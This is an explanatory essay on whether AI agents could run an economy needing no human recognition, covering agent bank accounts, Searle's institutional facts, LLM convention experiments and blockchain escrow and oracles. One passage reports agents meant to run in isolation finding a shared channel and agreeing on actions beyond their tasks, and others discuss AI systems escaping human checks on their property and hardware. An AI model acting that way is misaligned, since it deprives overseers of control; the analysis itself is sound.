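# Could AI agents run an economy that needs no human recognition?

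## What would an AI economy without people be?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps. Some agents can now buy, sell and hold assets, and researchers have started to ask how far a market of such agents could separate from the human economy. In the extreme case, AI agents would trade with one another, enforce their own agreements and keep their own machines running, whether or not any person recognized their property, contracts or money. Nobody has built such an economy. Parts of it exist, but a market can have one part without the others. For example, a market without human customers could still depend on human judges and on the people who make its chips.

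### Agents that hold money and trade

The simplest way for an agent to hold money is through an account that a company opens for it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account from which AI agents can move money under set permissions. Three months earlier, Mastercard had launched a service that lets agents transact with each other, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

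The alternative to a bank account is a cryptographic wallet, where whoever holds a secret key controls the funds and no bank checks anyone's identity. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, expect independent agents to rely on such wallets because an agent has no personal identity to show a bank. They count an agent as self-funding when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends over the same period on running its model, tools, rented servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. A self-funding agent still depends on finding paying customers and on a rented host, whose owner can shut it down however much money it has.

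Agents can also bargain with one another without supervision. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which 69 employees of the company each got a $100 budget and a Claude agent to trade for them. The agents negotiated over more than 500 items on the office chat platform and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without human intervention once trading began. The employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them in person.

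In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), one agent ran an office shop and another served as its chief executive. People still checked purchases before the shop paid for them, delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of a large load of onions for January. A staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans that kind of contract, and the chief executive agent called it off. The agents had negotiated the terms themselves, but human law determined whether those terms could bind anyone.

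### The sandbox economy

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors mostly work at Google DeepMind, examines how separate such markets might become. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another, and classifies these economies by origin and permeability. People may build a sandbox economy intentionally, or it may emerge as a side effect of many people adopting agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside can affect the human economy and events outside can affect the agents.

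| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Emergent** | Agents simply take part in the existing human economy | Some separation arises unplanned, for instance because people and AI agents find it hard to transact |
| **Intentional** | Designers let agents trade with outsiders, within guardrails | Designers seal off a market in order to test agents safely |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading toward a vast, unplanned agent economy that is permeable to the human one. They worry that failures among AI agents could spread to the wider economy. Automated trading is thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and AI agents could fail in a similar way. One remedy they consider is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

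They do not recommend sealing the border completely, because "a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless". Agents are useful when they book a hotel or help with research for somebody, which means dealing with people and businesses that use ordinary money. The sealed test market is only a partial exception, since people want information from it about how the agents behave, and that information has to get out. This is a good reason to expect that nobody would set up a permanently sealed agent economy on purpose. It does not show that one could not exist, because an economy with no human customers would not have to offer people anything of value.

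Permeability also conflates several ways an economy can depend on people. A market might exclude human buyers but still run on servers that people repair every week.

### Three kinds of closure

An economy is *closed in trade* if its members trade only with one another. It is *closed in rules* if its property, money and contracts depend only on acceptance by its own members, who accept a rule when they treat it as binding in practice. It is *closed in production* if it can maintain and replace its physical base (the power, chips, buildings, networks and machines the agents run on) without human work. An economy can be closed in any one of these ways without being closed in the other two.

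An economy closed only in trade, where agents trade just with each other, already exists in the laboratory. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) set up 24 worlds of six agents each, running on GPT and DeepSeek models. Every agent started with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day plus a little more for each call to its model, and dropped out at zero. It could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, and could give or lend it to the other five. Nobody told the agents to trade, but in many of the worlds they made transfers and loans and promised each other access to work. They had no outside trading partners, but they were still subject to outside rules, because the researchers' software checked every action and kept every balance, and people supplied the computers.

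One of Zhang and Shang's experiments is relevant to any money that agents might issue for themselves. In four worlds, they left the energy balances visible but removed their effect, so an agent with no energy could carry on as before. Transfers fell to 1, compared with 41 in the matched worlds where energy still mattered, though agents kept competing for the puzzles, which were still scarce. Four worlds is a small sample, but the drop is steep, and the most likely explanation is that agents had transferred energy because it bought something they needed.

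Closure in rules alone so far exists only as a blueprint. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents hold identities independent of any human operator, own assets, make binding agreements and build reputations on a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep by a common procedure. It describes agents as "economic peers to humans", so they would trade with people all the time. If agents alone honoured the record, and dealt with people on whatever terms people would accept, their economy would be closed in rules but open in trade, and it would still run on hardware that people make.

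Closure in production alone does not exist yet. An example would be an industrial estate where robots generate the power, make the chips and build more robots, while a company with human shareholders owns the whole site under ordinary law and sells the output to ordinary customers. Writers use the term self-sufficient AI for AI systems and a physical base that could keep running and growing if every human died. The estate might meet that definition even though people would still own it.

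### Three firms and one token

Suppose AI agents run three firms. The compute firm has a hall of servers and sells computing time. The repair firm has a fleet of robots and fixes machines. The power firm has a field of solar panels and batteries and sells electricity. They pay each other in a token and record who holds what on their own shared ledger.

In one month the compute firm pays the power firm 60 tokens and the repair firm 40. It earns 70 from the power firm and 30 from the repair firm for computing time. The repair firm pays the power firm 30 for electricity, and the power firm pays the repair firm 20 for repairs. Every firm ends the month with the balance it started with. No person has bought or sold anything, but each firm still needs things from people.

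| Firm | What it must buy from outside | Human rules it relies on | Human work behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute firm | New chips and drives | Title or a lease for the server hall | Making chips, putting up buildings |
| Repair firm | Motors, sensors, spare parts | Ownership of the robots | Making robots, fixing what robots cannot |
| Power firm | Panels, batteries, transformers | Title to the land, a permit to generate | Mining, manufacturing, installation |

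Given the first column, the monthly circuit can stay closed only while the spare parts last. The chips eventually wear out, and the chip maker wants dollars for new ones. The compute firm then has to sell computing time to somebody who has dollars, so the economy is no longer closed in trade. Any economy that is closed in trade but open in production runs down its stock this way, unless someone else supplies the physical base for free, as the researchers did in the six-agent worlds.

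The items in the second column are less tangible. The title deed changes how people behave towards the field, but the solar panels work just as well without a deed.

### Brute facts and institutional facts

The American philosopher John Searle spent much of his career on how a piece of paper can have that effect. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) separates brute facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks, from institutional facts, which exist only because people accept them. A rough test is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The earth would still pull on the moon, but a twenty-dollar bill could not be money. Institutional facts are still facts, so a person who believes the bill is a bus ticket is wrong. In the example, it is a brute fact that the panels turn sunlight into current and an institutional fact that the power firm owns them.

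Searle uses a parable to show how a function can come to depend on acceptance instead of physical structure. A community builds a wall around its dwellings, and the wall keeps strangers out because it is hard to climb. Over the years it decays into a line of stones that anyone could step across. If people still treat the line as a boundary, it does the job the wall once did, even though it no longer physically blocks anyone. The line now has what Searle calls a status function, which a thing can perform only because a group accepts that it has a certain status.

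Searle's general formula for this is "X counts as Y in context C". A printed slip (X) counts as twenty dollars (Y) in the United States (C). An entry on the three firms' ledger counts as ten tokens among the three firms, but as nothing at the chip maker's. The token needs no coin or note behind it, because on his account money requires only a system of recorded numbers that go down for the buyer and up for the seller. The formula can also be applied to its own results. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, and the promise counts as entering a contract.

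The status carries rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. An owner may decide who uses the field and must pay the tax on it. Everyone else who accepts the ownership gets a reason to act that does not depend on what they want. For example, a passer-by who could use some copper cable leaves it where it is because it belongs to someone. Searle also expresses the idea in a second formula, "We accept (S has power (S does A))", where S is whoever holds the status and A is what it allows them to do.

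Property and money then depend on who "we" are and how far their acceptance extends. Searle borrows a case from the economist Hernando de Soto. In countries such as Egypt, many people hold land that those around them acknowledge as theirs, but banks will not lend against it because they have no deed to prove ownership. The three firms' token is in a similar position. Searle was writing about acceptance by people, and whether acceptance by AI agents could create property or money is a separate question.

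### Withdrawing recognition

If a status exists only through acceptance, so does the power that comes with it. Without that acceptance, Searle writes, "your power is not worth a damn". Suppose a very rich AI system holds bank balances, shares and long leases on data centres. Its wealth can get people to do things only because bank clerks, judges and security guards treat those holdings as binding. If they stopped, the balance would be just a number in a database and the lease just a text file. People could take away this part of the system's power by refusing to honour its claims, without having to outwit it.

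The check works only to the extent that the system needs what people are withholding. Refusing to recognise the three firms' token would change little, since the firms could keep paying each other in it. Ignoring the power firm's title to its land would matter a great deal, because people could then walk in and take the panels. Refusing to sell chips would harm the firms slowly, as their servers failed. But if the firms made all their own parts and could physically keep people off the land, people would have nothing left to withhold that the firms needed.

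Governments can formally withdraw recognition. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) points out that states, which guarantee and enforce rights, can block access to them by refusing or withdrawing legal identity. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes instead that an AI should have inalienable legal ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing resources it needs to exist. A government could not lawfully take these back, but the ownership would still be a status function and would last only as long as people upheld the law.

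Withdrawal also has to be collective, because an agent whose account is closed by one bank can move to another. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about permeability. It results from human choices, but no single actor controls it, so changing it requires many parties to act together.

Power may depend less on acceptance than Searle thought. Han, in *Searle's Theory of Social Reality and Some Social Reality*, objects that the theory generalises from democratic societies and cannot explain how dictatorships survive. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, grants that nearly every known political system backs its institutions with soldiers and police, but holds that the institutions work only insofar as people accept them, and notes how insecure Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini were. Han's objection weakens the idea that acceptance is a check on power, because frightened people will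 honour claims they would rather reject. Even so, a dictator needs soldiers and police who obey, and they can change their minds. An AI system guarded by machines would not need human soldiers or police.

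## Can AI agents create property and money among themselves?

Searle's account suggests an argument that a group of AI agents can have property and money of its own, even if no person recognises either. The premises are that property and money exist because a group accepts them, and that AI agents can accept rules in the sense that matters.

Most philosophers of institutions would agree with the claim about acceptance, but they disagree about what accepting a rule requires, and so about whether an AI agent can do it. Searle thinks it requires a shared state of mind, while others base it on mutual expectations, stable rules or written records. Each view leads to a different conclusion about the three firms in the earlier example, which pay one another in their own token.

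### Acceptance as a shared state of mind

Searle holds that people accept a status together. Philosophers call the way thoughts and words are about things "intentionality", and the kind that members of a group share "collective intentionality". In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, Searle (2010) treats "we intend" as basic, meaning that it can't be reduced to what I intend and what you intend. Ludwig retells Searle's example of people sitting around a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. Each has only a private intention to get there. If they were dancers performing a piece that ends with everyone running to the shelter, they would make the same movements but would be acting together.

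Like the people in the rain, the agents in the three firms may be acting individually. Each takes tokens because it can spend them, and the agents have not collectively accepted the tokens as money.

Searle also has a more basic doubt, about whether running a program is enough for a computer to understand anything. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a program's rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his later summary, that running a program "is not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". If he is right, an agent does not have intentions just by running its program, and so it has none to share. The firms would have a working payment system, but it would count as money only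 if the people behind the firms accepted it as money, so the economy would not be closed in rules.

One reply is that a language model's words do refer to things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a version of this reply by Grindrod, who draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan. On Millikan's theory, words are about the world if they do their job through a mapping between them and the world, and Grindrod argues that language models exploit such a mapping. The paper answers that this doesn't show that the model does so intentionally, as Searle's theory requires.

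Searle's conditions may also be too strict. *Evolutionarily Primitive Social Entities* (2026) objects that they require too much thought from participants to explain the social lives of animals without language. Searle can answer that these animals have social lives but no institutions, because institutions need language. That answer doesn't exclude language models, which do produce language, so the case against them depends on his Chinese room argument.

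Even if the Chinese room argument succeeds, the compute firm still gets its electricity. Searle's theory is about whether the token is really money and whether the agents have real obligations, and it does not predict that the payments would stop.

### Acceptance as mutual expectation

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume had a less demanding account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that, for Hume, a convention exists when each person plays a part in a system of actions because it serves their interest, given that the others do the same. For example, two men can row a boat in time without promising each other anything. Property starts in much the same way, when people leave one another's goods alone because each of them gains from the arrangement. In 1969 the American philosopher David Lewis developed the idea with game theory, treating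 a convention as one of several solutions to a coordination problem. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and each keeps to the side they expect the others to use.

On this view, the firms' token is money if each agent accepts it because it expects the others to. Among the three firms, the power firm owns its panels if the other two keep their robots off them and expect the same treatment in return.

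Expecting sounds as mental as intending, so a follower of Searle could object that a program does neither. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, answer that a definition built on human psychology can only find norms where machines happen to resemble people. They borrow an approach from research on animals and propose three tests of behaviour:

1. Does behaviour in the group become more uniform?
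2. Does the uniformity depend, or did it once depend, on members being able to reward or punish one another?
3. Do similar groups settle on different rules?

The last test excludes cases like the race among high-speed trading firms, where competition pushes every market to the same result, the fastest trading that technology allows. A group of agents can pass all three tests whatever goes on inside each agent.

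### Rules in equilibrium

*Institutions, rules, and equilibria* (Hindriks and Guala, 2014) models Hume's idea of property as a small game about land. The same game applies to two firms whose robots compete for the same charging bay. The first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's.

| | B uses the bay | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the bay** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A stays out** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

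A set of choices is an equilibrium if neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two obvious equilibria. In one, A uses the bay and B stays out, and in the other, B uses it and A stays out. But each firm would rather be the user. If both decided by tossing a coin, each would average (0 + 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

The two firms can do better with a rule that whoever arrives first uses the bay. The second to arrive stays out, because going in would earn it 0 instead of 1, and the first has no reason to leave. If each firm arrives first half the time, each averages 1.5. Hindriks and Guala call this simple institution "property*", with an asterisk because real ownership covers more than use.

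Hindriks and Guala require more than stable behaviour of this kind. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor, and the intruder nearly always gives way to the butterfly that got there first. The butterflies follow the same rule as the firms, but they cannot follow any other. Hindriks and Guala therefore also require the parties to represent the rule in symbols, which lets people invent new rules and switch between them. They think acceptance may then consist only of preferences, expectations and common knowledge, where everyone knows the rule, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Understanding Institutions*, which reviews a later book by Guala in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that an account like this would make theories of shared intention superfluous if it succeeded.

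AI agents seem much better placed than butterflies, since they can state a rule, discuss it and adopt a different one. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues, however, that training a model to predict the next word captures the language of roles and obligations but not the roles and obligations themselves. This would be a serious problem if agents had to understand institutions as citizens do, but property* only requires them to represent the rule and act on it.

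A more serious complaint is that the rule contains no rights. It only specifies when each firm goes in and when it stays out. An owner in Searle's sense could leave the bay empty all year, and everyone else would still have a duty to keep out, even if they would gain by going in. Hindriks and Guala reply that "property" is a convenient name for the link between arriving first and being the one who may use the bay, and that the firms would behave the same way without the word.

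The reply works as long as the payoffs stay the same. If firm B buys a robot that can push A's robot aside without losing anything, B gets a payoff of 2 by going in even when it arrives second, so the rule is no longer an equilibrium. A person with a sense of duty might still stay out. Whether an AI agent would depends on its training and on what the other agents would do to it afterwards.

### Records

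The Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris holds that a social object is a recorded act. Cunha, Hübner and de Brito (2021), in *Coupling purposes with status-functions in artificial institutions*, explain that for him documents create social objects as well as describing them, and keep them going after the people who made them have left or forgotten. A loan, for example, can outlast everyone's memory of the conversation where the parties agreed to it.

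Cunha and his co-authors combine ideas from Ferraris and Searle to design institutions for software agents. In their example, a bookshop has a written rule that a transfer counts as a payment, and a record of what payments are for. An agent whose goal is to get a book can look up which action achieves that goal, even if its programmer gave the goal a different name.

The three firms fit this theory well. Their ledger is a list of recorded acts, and an agent that started running this morning can read who owned what last year. But a record doesn't settle ownership by itself, because anybody can start a second ledger with different owners, and the agents still have to choose which one to follow. Ferraris can say that records work by reminding readers what an object is for, but this requires readers to act on the reminder, so his theory still depends on acceptance. It better explains how an institution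 among agents could last than why agents would accept it in the first place.

Only Searle's theory gives a reason in principle why AI agents could not have institutions. Under the other theories, the answer depends largely on how agents behave, which researchers have begun to test.

### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether groups of language models would settle on a shared name without anyone choosing it for them. In the main experiment, each group had 24 agents running on the same model. The researchers' program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters as the name. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five encounters.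 The researchers prompted it to maximise its points but did not mention that it belonged to a group.

All four models reached a consensus, three of them by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached one. In a test of one Llama model with two letters, Q and M, an agent that had just matched its partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. Whichever letter gets ahead therefore tends to spread, which seems to be how the groups reach consensus.

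The groups also developed preferences that their members did not start with. With no memory of earlier encounters, agents running on that model showed no clear preference, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By the third encounter, agents chose M 56.3% of the time, and groups favoured M as their final choice.

The researchers then added committed agents that always used the rival name. With one model, a committed group of 2% was enough to overturn a settled convention, while with another it took 67%. With a third, the group abandoned its weaker convention without any committed agents. Earlier experiments with people had put the tipping point at about 25%. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) describes a run at that share, in which six committed agents in a group of 24 overturned a convention within 162 interactions.

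The size of the committed group needed to change a convention depends on which two conventions are competing. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair for which 3% of a DeepSeek population could tip the rest one way, but tipping them back took more than 63%. A group that resists a direct challenge can sometimes be moved in two easier steps, first to a third convention and then to the intended one, though fewer than a tenth of these two-step routes reduced the total number of committed agents required.

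Agents that stick to one choice can change a population's choice with smaller numbers if they are well connected. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 agents using choice rules taken from four models. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to change the population's choice was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they had the fewest connections. If agents chose a currency or a ledger in the same way, an outsider could move a whole market to a rival ledger by running a few well-connected agents that refused to use any other.

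The naming game passes Anagnou and Salge's tests, but they point out that the experimenters gave the agents a stake in matching by awarding points for it. They also discuss a 2026 follow-up in which, above a certain population size, the same word won every time. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Above it, the model's built-in preferences determine which word wins, so the result no longer counts as an arbitrary convention.

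Some evidence comes from outside these games. Flint and colleagues cite a case where agents that were supposed to run in isolation discovered a shared channel and, within hours, developed conventions for communicating. Within days they had agreed on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

Agreeing on a name is much easier than agreeing on who owns something. Everyone can use a name at once, and nobody in the naming game gains by using the wrong one. In the charging-bay game, one firm gets 2 while the other gets 1, and the loser might be able to change that by force. The experiments are good evidence that AI agents can arrive at a shared rule and keep to it without a person choosing it for them, but they provide little evidence about whether agents would respect each other's claims when they would gain more by taking the thing.

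### Why take a token?

For money to work, agents must give up something useful for something they cannot use. In a simplified version of the three-firm economy, the compute firm wants only electricity, the power firm wants only repairs and the repair firm wants only computing time. No two of them can barter, because each firm's supplier has no use for what that firm sells. The compute firm, for example, cannot trade computing time for electricity because the power firm wants only repairs.

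In 1989, the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright built a model of how traders come to use a good as money. QuantEcon's *Money as a Medium of Exchange among Artificially Intelligent Agents* explains the model. Three types of trader meet in random pairs and can exchange three goods. Each type makes one good and wants another. A trader who makes good 3 and wants good 2 may never meet anyone who wants the opposite trade. But the trader can exchange good 3 for good 1, and later exchange good 1 for good 2. Good 1 serves as money for this trader, who accepts it only to trade it away.

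The firms' token works the same way, except that nobody consumes it. Suppose a job costs a firm 6 to do, and the token it receives can buy something worth 10. If p is the chance that the firm can spend the token, the firm gains by accepting it when 10p > 6, or p > 0.6. All the firms accept the token if they expect the others to, because p is then close to 1, and all refuse it if they expect the others to refuse, because p is then 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though the token is the same in each.

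Very simple programs can learn to use money. Around 1990, Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent put artificial agents into the Kiyotaki–Wright economy. Each agent had a list of if-then rules, such as "if I hold good 1 and my partner holds good 3, propose a trade", and tracked how well each rule had worked. In most of the economies, trade settled into an equilibrium even when the agents started with random rules. QuantEcon reports that the agents also learned to accept a token that had no use of its own. These programs can hardly be said to have a collective intention, so a token can start circulating without meeting Searle's condition, even if that condition adds something else to money.

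Language models did worse in a small experiment that Imas and a co-author describe in *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?* Each agent started with one good and wanted another. Barter worked in tiny groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Letting agents issue IOUs helped only a little, and the IOUs never became money, even though the models could explain in conversation why using them that way would make sense. When the experimenters set up an exchange with money, the success rate reached 100%.

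The older programs may have done differently because they could learn from a long series of trades. The result suggests that AI agents may need somebody to design their money, at least for now. Needing a designer would not make the money depend on human recognition. A person could write the rules for a token and have no further involvement, and the token would still be closed in rules if only AI agents accepted it from then on.

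### A known last day

Unlike gold or electricity, money of this kind can become worthless today if everyone knows when trading will end. If people are going to shut down all three firms at midnight on 31 December, and every agent knows it, a firm offered a token for the last job of the year will refuse because it will have no chance to spend it. The firm offered a token for the job before that can foresee the refusal, so it refuses too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier job, so no firm will accept a token even today. *Fiat Exchange in Finite Economies* quotes the economists David Cass and Karl Shell, who compared money in this position to a "hot potato" that nobody wants to be left holding.

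This problem has two standard solutions. The first is to give the token a guaranteed value at the end, for instance by having somebody promise to redeem it for dollars. But then its value depends on a promise from outside the economy, and also on human law if a human company made the promise. The second is to always have some chance of another trade. If q is the chance that the economy survives until the firm can spend its token, the firm gains by accepting the token when 10pq > 6. Even if everyone else is sure to accept, q has to be above 0.6.

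People seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Is Money Essential?*, Jiang, Norman and colleagues ran laboratory economies with a fixed end. Introducing money raised output substantially in the versions where accepting it could be an equilibrium, but not in the others. Nobody has shown that AI agents would reason back from a distant end date and refuse money now. If they did, people could destroy the agents' money by announcing a shutdown that the agents believed, long before turning off any machines.

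Even if nobody shuts them down, the three firms may eventually stop operating because they cannot replace their chips. The token could keep circulating for years because no one knows exactly when the last server will fail, but it would become harder to spend as that failure approached.

### Whom the rules bind

Even if none of this goes wrong, and the three firms have a stable token and a ledger that all their agents respect, a woman could drive a truck to the power firm's field and start loading the solar panels. The ledger lists the power firm as the owner, and every agent in the economy agrees, but this gives her no reason to stop. She is not part of the "we" in Searle's formula. She has never followed the rule that the first to arrive keeps the field, and she can ignore a record kept by other people's software.

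The agents' rules might matter to her if she wanted something from the agents, because they could refuse to buy the panels back or to trade with her at all. Their refusal is no threat if she plans to put the panels on her own roof.

Someone could object on other grounds. If a company owns the panels under ordinary law, it can sue her, but that claim depends on human recognition. If AI agents are the kind of beings that people can wrong, taking the panels might be wrong whether or not the other firms honoured the power firm's title. The agents cannot create a duty for her just by agreeing among themselves that she has one.

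Conversely, a court can declare that the panels belong to the woman, and the agents may still treat the power firm as the owner. But unlike the agents, the court can send people to fetch the panels.

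## What can a shared ledger enforce without a court?

A court has to send people for the solar panels because panels are physical objects. A token is only an entry in a record, so whoever can change the record can enforce a decision about the token without going anywhere. A blockchain spreads that power over many computers, all applying the same rules to every entry. This can replace much of what banks and courts do for payments, but it does far less for panels.

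### Keys and balances

Suppose the repair firm owes the compute firm 30 tokens. The repair firm's agent has a secret key, which is a very large number that its software picked at random, and a public key that the software calculated from it. The calculation is easy in that direction, and nobody is supposed to be able to reverse it. The payment takes four steps:

1. The agent writes a message that moves 30 tokens from its account to the compute firm's and numbers it as payment 17.
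2. It uses the secret key to produce a signature for that message, and sends both to the computers that keep the ledger.
3. Each computer uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message, which it can do without learning the secret key. It also checks that the account holds 30 tokens and that payment 17 has not already gone through.
4. If everything is in order, each computer takes 30 from one balance and adds 30 to the other.

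*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the research group IC3, describes owning a bitcoin as just being the recipient in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin ledger. The ledger doesn't check who or what the signer is, so an AI agent can pass its checks as easily as a person.

A thief with a copy of the key can pass the checks too. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, calls a private key a "bearer asset" because whoever has it can control the funds, and notes that nobody can reverse a finalised transfer under the ledger's normal rules. Owners can reduce the risk by splitting the power to sign among several machines. But the ledger keeps no separate record of the rightful owner, to whom a court could return the money.

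In Searle's terms, a private key gives its holder something close to a brute power, because the holder can change the ledger's balances regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Whether those balances count as money still depends on whether others accept them as money.

### How the computers agree

Signatures alone cannot stop the repair firm from spending the same 30 tokens twice, because it could sign one message paying the compute firm and another paying the power firm, and both signatures would be valid. Somebody has to decide which message came first. A bank can decide by itself, but the computers on a blockchain have to agree. Giving each computer one vote would not work, because a cheat could set up ten thousand of them, so blockchains tie influence to something expensive.

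Bitcoin uses *proof of work*. Computers called miners collect recent messages into a block and race to solve a puzzle they can solve only by trial and error. The winner adds its block to the chain and earns new coins and fees. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so anyone who alters an old payment must redo the work for every later block. The other computers follow the chain with the most work, so a careful seller waits for several more blocks before handing over the goods.

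Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, now uses *proof of stake*. Computers called validators lock up tokens as a deposit and vote on new blocks, with each vote weighted by the size of the deposit. A validator that votes for two conflicting blocks loses some of its deposit.

Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its payments. Algithami notes that pending transactions are usually public, so a trader can see a large purchase coming and get its own trade in first without breaking the ledger's rules.

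Agreement also takes seconds to minutes, according to Xu's *The Agent Economy*, while agents can act in milliseconds and might want to pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model. A payment channel lets them avoid waiting for the ledger on each purchase. Two firms lock a deposit on the ledger and privately exchange signed statements of how to divide it, updating the division with every small purchase. They post only the last statement. If one firm posts an old statement that favours it, the other can respond with the newer one, and on Bitcoin's Lightning network it can also take the cheating firm's share. The ledger works rather like a court in ordinary business, where most contracts never lead to a lawsuit but the possibility of one discourages cheating.

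### A sale of computing time

The repair firm wants a route that takes its robots past 200 machines in no more than 90 kilometres. Finding one takes a lot of computing, and the compute firm offers to do it for 30 tokens. Neither firm wants to go first. A smart contract can hold the money in escrow:

1. The firms agree on a program that contains the price, a table of distances, the 90-kilometre limit and a deadline of noon on Friday.
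2. The repair firm signs 30 tokens over to the program. From then on neither firm's key can move them.
3. The compute firm finds a route and submits it.
4. The program checks that the route visits all 200 machines and adds up the distances. If the total is 90 or less, it pays the compute firm.
5. If no valid route has arrived by the deadline, it returns the 30 tokens to the repair firm.

*The Agent Economy* describes a similar sale between two agents, in which the contract acts as agreement, escrow agent and court. That description is nearly right for this case, where the firms need to trust the program and the ledger but not each other.

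The sale works well because a route is hard to find but easy to check. If the repair firm had rented 100 hours on the servers instead, the program could not have checked whether the compute firm supplied them. One remedy is a cryptographic proof that a particular calculation was done correctly, but this takes a lot of computation for large AI models. The other is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that signs a statement of which code it ran. Allen and colleagues point out that buyers must then trust the chip's maker not to have kept a copy of the signing key. The firms would therefore still depend on the honesty of a human company, even if they did not use human courts.

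A power cut on Thursday night makes the compute firm miss the deadline by ten minutes through no fault of its own, and the program returns the money. A judge might have excused the delay. Allen and colleagues observe that ordinary contracts leave a great deal unsaid because courts can fill the gaps, while ledger programs need exact terms in advance. The firms could name an arbitrator, possibly another AI agent, with power to divide the escrow. The arbitrator would be a kind of court, but it would need no human recognition as long as the disputed tokens were already in the program.

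### What a ledger only records

Many entries on a ledger are about things that the ledger cannot move.

| Entry | What the ledger's software can do | What somebody still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 tokens go to the compute firm | Change both balances | Nothing |
| The power firm owns 400 solar panels | Store the owner's name | Keep others away from the panels |
| The repair firm has fixed an inverter | Store the report | Find out whether it is true |
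| The repair firm will pay 20 tokens next month | Pay them if a contract already holds them | Collect them if no contract does |

The limit in the last row restricts credit. A program can take tokens that a borrower has locked up, but it cannot collect from an empty account. A firm that needs a loan because it has no tokens has none to offer as security. Lenders could rely on its reputation instead, but then its reason to repay would come from something other than the ledger.

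The third row is an example of the *oracle problem*. An oracle is a service that brings outside information onto a ledger. If the power firm puts 20 tokens in escrow for an inverter repair, the repair firm gains by reporting that the job is done, and the power firm gains by denying it. A sensor on the inverter could report instead, but the power firm owns the sensor and could unplug it.

Allen and colleagues explain that an oracle can guarantee where a report came from, but not whether it is correct. If a contract depends on the weather in New York, the oracle can show that a certain website reported rain, but not that it rained. Better equipment does not fully solve this. In another of the survey's examples, somebody displays an AI-generated picture on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its photos, which produces a misleading photo with a valid signature.

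Asking several reporters helps only if they are independent. Suppose five agents inspect the inverter, the majority decides, and anyone in the minority loses a deposit. If three of them lie together, the two honest agents lose their deposits, because the ledger can detect a lie only by checking whether a report disagrees with the majority.

*The Agent Economy* concedes that present oracles rely on data feeds run by people or on trusted third parties, and calls for new designs. But an oracle need not be human. A robot from the compute firm could test the inverter, and the other firms might have good reasons to believe its report. The oracle problem shows that agents would have to trust somebody about events in the physical world, but it doesn't show that they would have to trust a person.

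### The cost of a trustworthy record

The computers that keep a ledger use power and wear out. Proof of work can make these costs very large. The economist Eric Budish explained why in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (2018).

A buyer could pay for electricity, use it, and then produce a longer chain of blocks that omits the payment. To do this, the buyer must outspend the honest miners for as long as the attack lasts. Competition pushes miners' spending up to about what they earn, so if they earn P per block, an attack lasting k blocks costs roughly kP. The ledger is safe only if kP is greater than V, the value an attacker could gain. Miners must therefore earn more than V/k per block, whether or not anybody ever attacks.

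The three firms make payments totalling 250 tokens a month. If the most anyone could steal is 50 tokens, a block takes ten minutes, and an attack takes ten blocks, then each block has to earn the miners at least 5 tokens. A 30-day month has 4,320 blocks, so the firms would pay 21,600 tokens a month to protect 250 tokens of trade. Doubling the possible theft to 100 tokens would double the bill. With one block a day, security would cost 150 tokens a month, but sellers would have to wait ten days for each payment to become safe. All these costs are too low, because a successful attacker would also collect the miners' earnings on its own blocks.

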